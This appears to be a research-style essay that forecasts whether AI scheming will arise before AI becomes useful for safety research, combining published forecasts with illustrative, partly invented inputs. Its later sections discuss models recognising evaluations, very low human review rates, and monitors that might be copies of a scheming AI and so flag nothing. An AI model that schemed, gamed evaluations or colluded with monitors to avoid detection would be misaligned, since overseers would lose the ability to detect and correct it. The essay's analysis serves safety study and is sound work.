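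The definition of U matters more here than it would if AI progressed at a constant speed. Suppose AI automates research at 12 OOMs and starts to scheme at 14. If U is the date of research automation, W is four months. If U is instead the date AI reaches 6 OOMs, because it is already useful enough for a developer's purposes, W is four years and four months, since progress is slower before research is automated. Developers who wait for AI that can do everything would therefore give up the first four years of the safe period.

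The AI Futures Project found a related pattern in its own model. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), takeoff was very fast (a ratio b below 0.7) in 17% of all simulations, but in 35% of those where a superhuman coder arrived in 2027. This is partly because some parameters make automation more powerful both before and after that milestone, and partly because the modellers linked how fast AI improves at coding to how fast its research taste improves.

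An early U therefore tends to come with a fast takeoff, which shortens any positive interval that follows. Kokotajlo was not sure about this. Part of him thought that a late takeoff should be extremely fast, because vast amounts of compute will have accumulated by then and the first methods to cross the relevant thresholds will probably use it inefficiently, leaving a lot of room for improvement. If so, a longer wait for useful AI wouldn't mean a longer interval after it arrives. A forecaster who uses the model's runs without adjustment assumes, without arguing for it, that earlier takeoffs tend to be faster.

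### Does a slow takeoff go with hard alignment?

A slow takeoff gives developers more time between capability levels, but they might also need more. Greenblatt, Lifland and Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed this in the comments on Raemon's *The title is reasonable* (2025), an essay about the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

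Greenblatt had imagined a million AIs, somewhat smarter than people, each spending 100 years on alignment. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought developers were very unlikely to get that much work out of AI without substantially slowing down first.

Greenblatt replied with a rough calculation. He assumed that a company spends 5% of its resources on safety and the rest on capabilities, and has non-scheming AI good enough to take over all safety work. He guessed that more than 100,000 copies of this AI would each need to work for 20 years, and finish before AI became three standard deviations more capable. At 40 times human speed, 20 years of work takes six months, and he thought it 65% likely that capabilities would reach that level sooner. But the AIs doing the safety work would improve along the way, so he estimated that they would need only about 0.05 years, or less than three weeks.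 He put the chance that things would be fine from that point on at roughly 80%.

Like the shared shock C, anything that only makes AI labour more plentiful or effective mostly helps both alignment and capabilities. Greenblatt's result therefore depends mainly on how much labour is needed for alignment compared with capabilities.

Lifland objected to treating two linked quantities as unrelated. If extra research labour yields little progress in capabilities, it probably yields little in safety too. Greenblatt restated the reason as a common cause, such as small experiments and theory failing to generalise to bigger systems. Alignment would then tend to take more labour if takeoff is slow and less if it is fast. Lifland claimed that including this link should make the probability of success more extreme.

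The arithmetic is the same as for W. Success depends on the labour available minus the labour required, both on a logarithmic scale. If the two rise and fall together, their difference varies less, and its sign is more predictable. Suppose each is normal on that scale with a standard deviation of 1 OOM:

| Correlation between labour available and labour required | Chance of success if the median supply is about three times the median requirement | Chance of success if it is about a third |
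| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 61% | 39% |
| 0 | 64% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.8 | 79% | 21% |

An optimist becomes more optimistic and a pessimist more pessimistic.

Greenblatt agreed with most of the reasoning about a common cause and accepted that his analysis left it out, but at first he didn't see why including it should make his probability more extreme. Lifland explained that Greenblatt had used a fixed labour requirement, and had to make it uncertain before he could correlate it with takeoff speed. The uncertainty pulls the probability towards 50%, and the correlation pushes it away again. With the spreads in the table, a fixed requirement gives the optimist 69%, an uncertain one gives 64%, and adding a correlation of 0.5 brings it back to 69%. Lifland's correction would therefore raise Greenblatt's 80% only if the correlation were strong enough to outweigh the added uncertainty.

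That added uncertainty is large. Habryka pointed out that 100,000 AIs working for 20 years do a fiftieth of the work of a million AIs working for 100 years. Greenblatt replied that differences of this size (1.7 OOMs) were within his margin of error for how much labour alignment needs.

The link has a similar effect on the length of W. Suppose AI progresses at either 2 or 6 OOMs a year after it becomes useful, and scheming begins either 3 OOMs above that level (hard alignment) or 9 OOMs above it (easy alignment). The possible intervals are:

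| | Hard alignment | Easy alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow takeoff | 1.5 years | 4.5 years |
| Fast takeoff | 6 months | 1.5 years |

If all four cases are equally likely, the chance of at least one usable year is 75% and the chance of at least two is 25%. If a slow takeoff always goes with hard alignment and a fast one with easy alignment, W is 1.5 years either way, and the two chances become 100% and 0%. If the pairing is reversed, W is either six months or 4.5 years, and both chances are 50%. A correlation in the direction Lifland suggests therefore raises the chance of getting one year of safe research but lowers the chance of getting two.

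There are reasons to expect the opposite link. Greenblatt's example was a world in which intelligence has a small, simple core that researchers can find largely from first principles. Finding it would make AI far more capable very quickly, and he thought alignment would be harder there. Pessimists such as Yudkowsky tend to expect both a sudden takeoff and hard alignment. This is a correlation across people's opinions, and a forecaster who pools one group's takeoff speeds with the same group's scheming estimates can build it into a forecast by accident.

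Shah made an argument similar to Lifland's. He argued that by the time AI can take over all safety work, capabilities research will also involve tasks that are hard to check, so AI that isn't scheming should do about equally well at both. Greenblatt thought capabilities research would still get better feedback. As an illustration, he supposed that safety research alone goes badly wrong in 10% of cases and capabilities research alone in another 10%. Shah thought 20% was a very high probability for exactly one of the two going wrong, and wanted to see an important structural difference between them before accepting it.

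Greenblatt suggested that the difference might be scheming itself, because schemers try to avoid detection, and an AI that studies a more capable schemer will get poor feedback. Shah conceded this for research into what leads to scheming, but noted that much other safety research doesn't require real schemers. For example, interpretability research can make progress on ordinary models, and researchers can test safeguards on models they have trained to be malicious. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research added that it's unclear whether such progress would reduce the risk of scheming.

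Greenblatt's point matters more for forecasting S. Lifland's link is plausible for safety work that resembles ordinary machine learning, where researchers run an experiment and see whether it worked. The safety work that would delay scheming resembles it least, so that work could fall behind even when capabilities research is going very well. A forecaster could reasonably include a modest positive link between slow takeoff and hard alignment, but should also run the model with the link reversed, because a fast takeoff with hard alignment produces the shortest positive intervals.

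## What interval do the forecasts of late 2026 imply?

The AI Futures Project's November forecasts give dates for useful AI, and the hazard table posted on LessWrong in November 2025 gives a chance of scheming at each level of capability. Combining them produces a distribution for W. The calculation below is only an illustration. Several of its inputs are invented, and neither group of forecasters has endorsed it.

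### The inputs

In November, Lifland and colleagues gave dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) that range from February 2027 to mid 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown. A simple distribution based on these has five equally likely dates: the first day of March 2027, August 2027, December 2027, July 2028 and December 2029. This puts a 60% chance on 2027, the year they all consider likely. The first four dates are close to results of their methods. The last is invented, to allow for slower progress than any of the methods predict.

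The more sceptical forecaster is Zvi Mowshowitz of thezvi, who puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50% but expects something close to SAR by the end of 2028. Five equally likely dates that fit this forecast are 1 July 2027, 1 December 2027, 1 June 2028, 1 December 2028 and 1 December 2031. They imply a 40% chance of SAR in 2027 and an 80% chance by the end of 2028. He is a fairly mild sceptic, since he thinks that anyone who gives superintelligence in 2027 a negligible chance is making a clear mistake.

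The hazard table puts research automation 12 OOMs above the AI of late 2025. Even at 3 OOMs a year, AI would take four years to get there, which is too late for SAR in 2027. To combine the table with these dates, the calculation treats the OOMs as marks on a scale of ability, where 12 means "able to automate AI research" however much effective compute that takes. A forecaster who thinks scheming depends on effective compute itself should not make this adjustment, and will get a much lower chance that scheming comes first.

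Forecasters also disagree about what happens after SAR. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if the recent acceleration compounds. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats METR's findings as a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect progress to keep accelerating after that.

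Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time usually think the bottleneck comes later, for example in collecting data from other fields, so METR's evidence gives them no reason to change their minds. This is a good objection to forecasting a short interval between SAR and TED-AI, but it doesn't affect the date of SAR.

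The full recipe is:

1. Draw a SAR date from one of the two lists.
2. Let capability rise at a constant pace from 0 OOMs on 1 December 2025 to 12 OOMs at SAR.
3. Put the Automated Coder (AC) at 10 OOMs, five sixths of the way to SAR. (This is invented, because the November update concentrates on later milestones.)
4. After SAR, let AI take either six months (fast) or two years (slow) to reach the table's Best Human level at 18 OOMs, and the same again to reach Superhuman at 24.
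5. Draw the level at which scheming starts. The chance is 10.3% for 0 to 6 OOMs, 19.6% for 6 to 12, 16.4% for 12 to 18 and 5.8% for 18 to 24, spread evenly within each range. In the remaining 47.9% of runs, scheming never starts.
6. Find the date on which the same run reaches that level, and subtract the date of AC or SAR.

Suppose a run has SAR in December 2027, 24 months after the starting point. AC then arrives in August 2027. If scheming starts at 9 OOMs, which the run reaches in June 2027, W is −2 months for AC and −6 months for SAR. If scheming starts at 15 OOMs instead, W for SAR is 3 months with fast progress and a year with slow progress.

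### The result

The medians and ranges below cover only the runs in which scheming comes.

| SAR dates based on | U | Pace after SAR | Median W (months) | 80% range (months) | Scheming first, if it comes | Scheming first, overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Project | AC | Fast | +2 | −14 to +12 | 45% | 23% |
| AI Futures Project | AC | Slow | +2 | −14 to +31 | 45% | 23% |
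| AI Futures Project | SAR | Fast | −2 | −19 to +7 | 57% | 30% |
| AI Futures Project | SAR | Slow | −2 | −19 to +26 | 57% | 30% |
| Mowshowitz | AC | Fast | +2 | −18 to +14 | 45% | 23% |
| Mowshowitz | AC | Slow | +2 | −18 to +33 | 45% | 23% |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | Fast | −3 | −25 to +7 | 57% | 30% |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | Slow | −3 | −25 to +26 | 57% | 30% |

The choice of forecaster makes little difference. It doesn't affect the chance that scheming comes first, because both versions use the same capability levels and hazards. The later dates mostly lengthen the negative intervals, and the pace after SAR changes only the long positive ones.

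All the medians are within three months of zero. A slightly different definition of an Automated Coder could change +2 months to −2, so we can't tell from the medians whether useful AI will come first.

If the runs without scheming are included, the median W for SAR is about 10 months with fast progress and 39 months with slow progress. These medians are sensitive to the chance that scheming never occurs, because that chance is 48% and there is no finite median once it reaches 50%.

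The chance of a negative interval is sensitive to the assumptions about scheming:

| Change to the calculation | Scheming before AC | Scheming before SAR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23% | 30% |
| Every hazard halved | 12% | 16% |
| Half as much weight on careful developers (Plans A–C) | 28% | 36% |
| SAR placed at the Best Human level | 23% | 46% |
| Hazards tied to effective compute, with SAR in December 2027 | 9% | 10% |
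| Greenblatt's figures from 2024 and 2025 | 4–25% | 4–25% |

If SAR is about a year away, there is reason to put less weight on careful developers, because Plans A and B give developers years for safety work and there is hardly time to arrange them. In the changed calculation, Plans A–C have a weight of 20%, Plan D 60% and Plan E 20%. The U forecast should affect the order of events only through these weights.

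SAR's level is also debatable. The AI Futures Model gives a SAR the research taste of a top human, which fits the Best Human level. But the definition of SAR compares a company's whole AI workforce with a team of people, and a huge number of fast AI researchers at only the Professional level might outperform that team. The hazard table also puts research automation at the Professional level, so the main calculation uses that level.

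With effective compute growing by 3 OOMs a year, SAR in December 2027 would arrive at only 6 OOMs, before most of the hazards apply. Greenblatt's row shows a range because AC and SAR both fall between the milestones for his 4% and 25% estimates. He has since lowered his odds, so the upper end is probably too high.

Lifland's worry is more immediate than a median near zero might suggest. After the November update he wrote, in a post that thezvi quotes, that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. He also expects SAR in 2027, so he is clearly not counting on a long safe interval, although his statement is neither a probability nor a date for scheming.

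### What near dates change

In the spring, a commenter on the AI Futures Project's update put the 25th percentile for full automation of AI research in mid 2028 and the median in early 2031, then decided that somewhat later dates were more accurate. Those two percentiles are more than two and a half years apart, compared with four months in the five dates based on the project's November forecasts. Some of that difference arises because different people made the forecasts, and some because a forecast was reduced to five dates, but the range of plausible dates for U has narrowed.

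As a result, knowing U exactly would hardly narrow the range for W. If SAR were certain to arrive in December 2027, the 80% range for W with fast progress would be −18 to +7 months instead of −19 to +7. Knowing the level at which scheming starts would help much more. If scheming were certain to start at 9 OOMs, W would be between −12 and −4 months for all five SAR dates. More work on U now would therefore do very little to improve forecasts of W, unless it also showed how scheming relates to research ability.

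An early SAR date also limits how negative W can be. In the hazard table, the AI of late 2025 has no chance of scheming, so if SAR comes in March 2027, scheming can't precede it by more than 15 months.

Part of that period is already over. In a run where scheming comes first, it may have started in an AI that exists today. With capability rising at a constant pace, the earlier SAR arrives, the further AI must already have come:

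| SAR arrives | Share of the way covered by December 2026 | Chance that scheming has already started | Share of the 30% that concerns existing AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2027 | 80% | 22% | 74% |
| December 2027 | 50% | 10% | 34% |
| December 2028 | 33% | 7% | 23% |
| February 2031 | 19% | 4% | 13% |

For an Automated Coder (AC), the shares in the last column are higher, at 94%, 44%, 29% and 17%. So if someone expects AC within weeks and gives a 23% chance that scheming comes first, that 23% is almost entirely about present systems. If SAR arrives at the end of 2027, about two thirds of the risk comes from AI that developers have not yet built.

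Assuming a constant pace probably overstates how far AI has come. If progress speeds up on the way to SAR, then for any given SAR date, today's AI is at a lower level than a constant pace implies, and more of the hazard is still ahead.

A forecaster who finds 22% absurdly high for current AI should reconsider the inputs. March may be too early for SAR, the hazards may be too high, or scheming may need some ability that research doesn't. The forecaster can't consistently keep both the early SAR date and the high chance of a negative interval while denying that current systems might well be scheming.

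### Updating on not having found scheming

Claims about present systems are at least open to evidence now. Suppose a forecaster starts with a probability q that an existing AI is scheming, and the checks so far would have found it with probability d. Assume also that the checks never raise a false alarm. There are two ways to find nothing. The AI may be scheming and escape detection, with probability q(1 − d), or it may not be scheming, with probability 1 − q. The chance that it is scheming, given that nobody has found it, is therefore

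q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

With q at 20% and d at 50%, the numerator is 10% and the denominator is 90%, so a clean record lowers the probability from 20% to 11%.

The next table also shows the effect on the chance that scheming precedes SAR, using the five AI Futures dates. The prior chance that scheming has already started averages 12% over those dates.

| Detection probability d | Chance that an AI is scheming, starting from 20% | Chance that scheming precedes SAR |
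| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 30% |
| 10% | 18% | 29% |
| 50% | 11% | 25% |
| 90% | 2% | 21% |
| 100% | 0% | 20% |

Even perfect detection leaves a 20% chance of a negative interval, since scheming could still start between now and SAR. If SAR were certain to arrive in March 2027, perfect detection would lower the chance from 30% to 10%, because more of the risk would be in AI that developers can already test.

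The value of d depends partly on how many of the checks are independent. If two independent tests each catch half of all schemers, together they catch 75%, which lowers the 20% to 6%. If every schemer that passes one test also passes the other, the second test adds nothing and the figure stays at 11%. The ability to recognise a test would help an AI pass all such tests, so the assumption of independence is probably too optimistic.

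Recent evidence suggests that d is low for standard evaluations. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI models are increasingly able to recognise evaluations and change their behaviour accordingly. They also report that standard alignment evaluations failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, such as Hacker-Opus. If a misaligned model passes a test as readily as an aligned one, the test's d is zero for that kind of model, but d might be higher for other kinds of schemer.

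Monitoring ordinary work avoids some of this problem, because an AI has less reason to think it is being tested. But people look at very little of that work. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's published figures that the company's monitoring system escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions for review. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, roughly one or two in a thousand. People review about 50 of those, or at most about 0.0001% of all agent activity.

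These percentages don't translate directly into d. Anthropic's reviewers choose from transcripts that AI has already filtered and summarised, and they could learn more from 50 well-chosen transcripts than from a million random ones. How often the AI misbehaves matters too. In a pessimistic case, reviewers pick at random from the flagged transcripts, so each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being read. If an AI did 100 incriminating things a week and the monitors flagged them all, people would have a 93% chance of seeing at least one within a year. If it did one a week, the chance would be under 3%.

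A clean record is therefore decent evidence that an AI isn't scheming constantly and carelessly, but very weak evidence that it isn't scheming on rare occasions. Human review also depends on the AI monitors that screen transcripts first. If those monitors are copies of the scheming AI, or share its aims, they might not flag anything, and the reviewers would then see only transcripts that show no scheming.

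The hazard table gives another reason to use a low d. Its hazards mostly describe scheming that developers can't see, so treating a developer's failure to see it as strong evidence against it would count the same fact twice. Outside investigations and better tools can still provide new evidence, but for the checks made so far, a d of 10% seems easier to defend than 50%. With d at 10%, finding no scheming should hardly change the forecast.

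### Scoring the two forecasts

Forecasts of U can be scored once the outcome is known. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. With the illustrative probabilities above, 60% from the AI Futures Project and 40% from Mowshowitz, SAR in 2027 would give them scores of 0.16 and 0.36. If 2027 passes without SAR, the scores swap. One outcome can't show who is the better forecaster, but scores over a series of milestones could.

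This works only if people agree on whether the milestone has arrived. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but says a more precise one with intermediate predictions would have been better. It tries to make the prediction precise enough to prove wrong, and describes what progress through 2027 would have to look like for the prediction to be on track. Intermediate predictions are especially useful when U is near, because forecasters can learn from them before that date.

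It can be hard to tell whether even a written threshold has been met. Anthropic's safety policy describes "dramatic acceleration" as AI progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with automation as a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it might soon meet this threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. SAR would be even harder to judge, because its definition depends on a company choosing between AIs and the best human researchers, a choice no company is likely to face.

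Forecasters could solve these problems by using a measurable event instead, such as a company running its AI research for a month with no human directing, carrying out, reviewing or authorising the work. Pistillo and colleagues say that frontier companies expect to reach that stage between 2027 and 2028. They propose that a US government body set a minimum standard for what companies disclose about it, because each company currently publishes its own measures when it chooses.

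Forecasts of S may never be scored. A question about whether scheming has begun would resolve as "no" if AI never schemes, but also, wrongly, if an AI schemes without being caught, and the forecaster couldn't tell which had happened. If somebody does catch an AI scheming, the date of the discovery only sets a latest possible date for S. A forecaster who predicted S in 2027 and saw the first discovery in 2030 might have been exactly right.

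Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will scheme by the end of 2028, but only a 20% chance that anyone would find out by then if it did. To get the best expected score on the question "Will AI have been caught scheming by the end of 2028?", the forecaster should answer 6%. Someone who reads that 6% as a forecast of scheming will greatly underestimate the risk. Published forecasts of discoveries therefore need a separate estimate of d before anyone can use them for S.

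A question about S that people could resolve would need:

- particular AI systems, such as every model that a named company used internally before a stated date
- observable behaviour, for instance covert action to gain lasting power over the developer, instead of a question about what the AI really wants
- a rule about tests, so that a model which schemes only after researchers train or prompt it to do so doesn't count
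- judges with access to internal records, and a standard of evidence they agree on beforehand
- a long enough delay before the final verdict for better auditing tools to appear
- an "unresolved" outcome for cases where the company refuses access or the evidence is too weak.

The delay is useful only if the company keeps the old model and its records. Judges in 2030 could then use 2030 tools to examine a 2027 model, similar to the repeat audits EleutherAI suggests. They might still miss something, but the score would depend less on what developers could detect in 2027.

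Access is the harder condition to meet. METR's investigation of Anthropic is a partial precedent. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on them. Judges could publish a verdict on scheming under similar terms without revealing a company's research methods. However, companies still decide whether to grant this access, and Mother Jones reports that critics question whether METR can serve as a check on a company whose cooperation it relies on. A company accused of having a scheming AI would have more reason to refuse access than one whose research is just progressing quickly.

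To score W itself, forecasters need questions about U and S that cover the same company and the same models. A simple version would be a question about which event happened first, with "scheming first", "useful AI first" and "no scheming found" as possible answers. Forecasters could give a probability for each answer and an estimate of d. "No scheming found" will probably be the most common answer for years, and we will learn little about W from it until the judges have some evidence of how many schemers their methods would miss. They could estimate that by testing the methods on models that other researchers have secretly trained to scheme, though schemers made on purpose may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.
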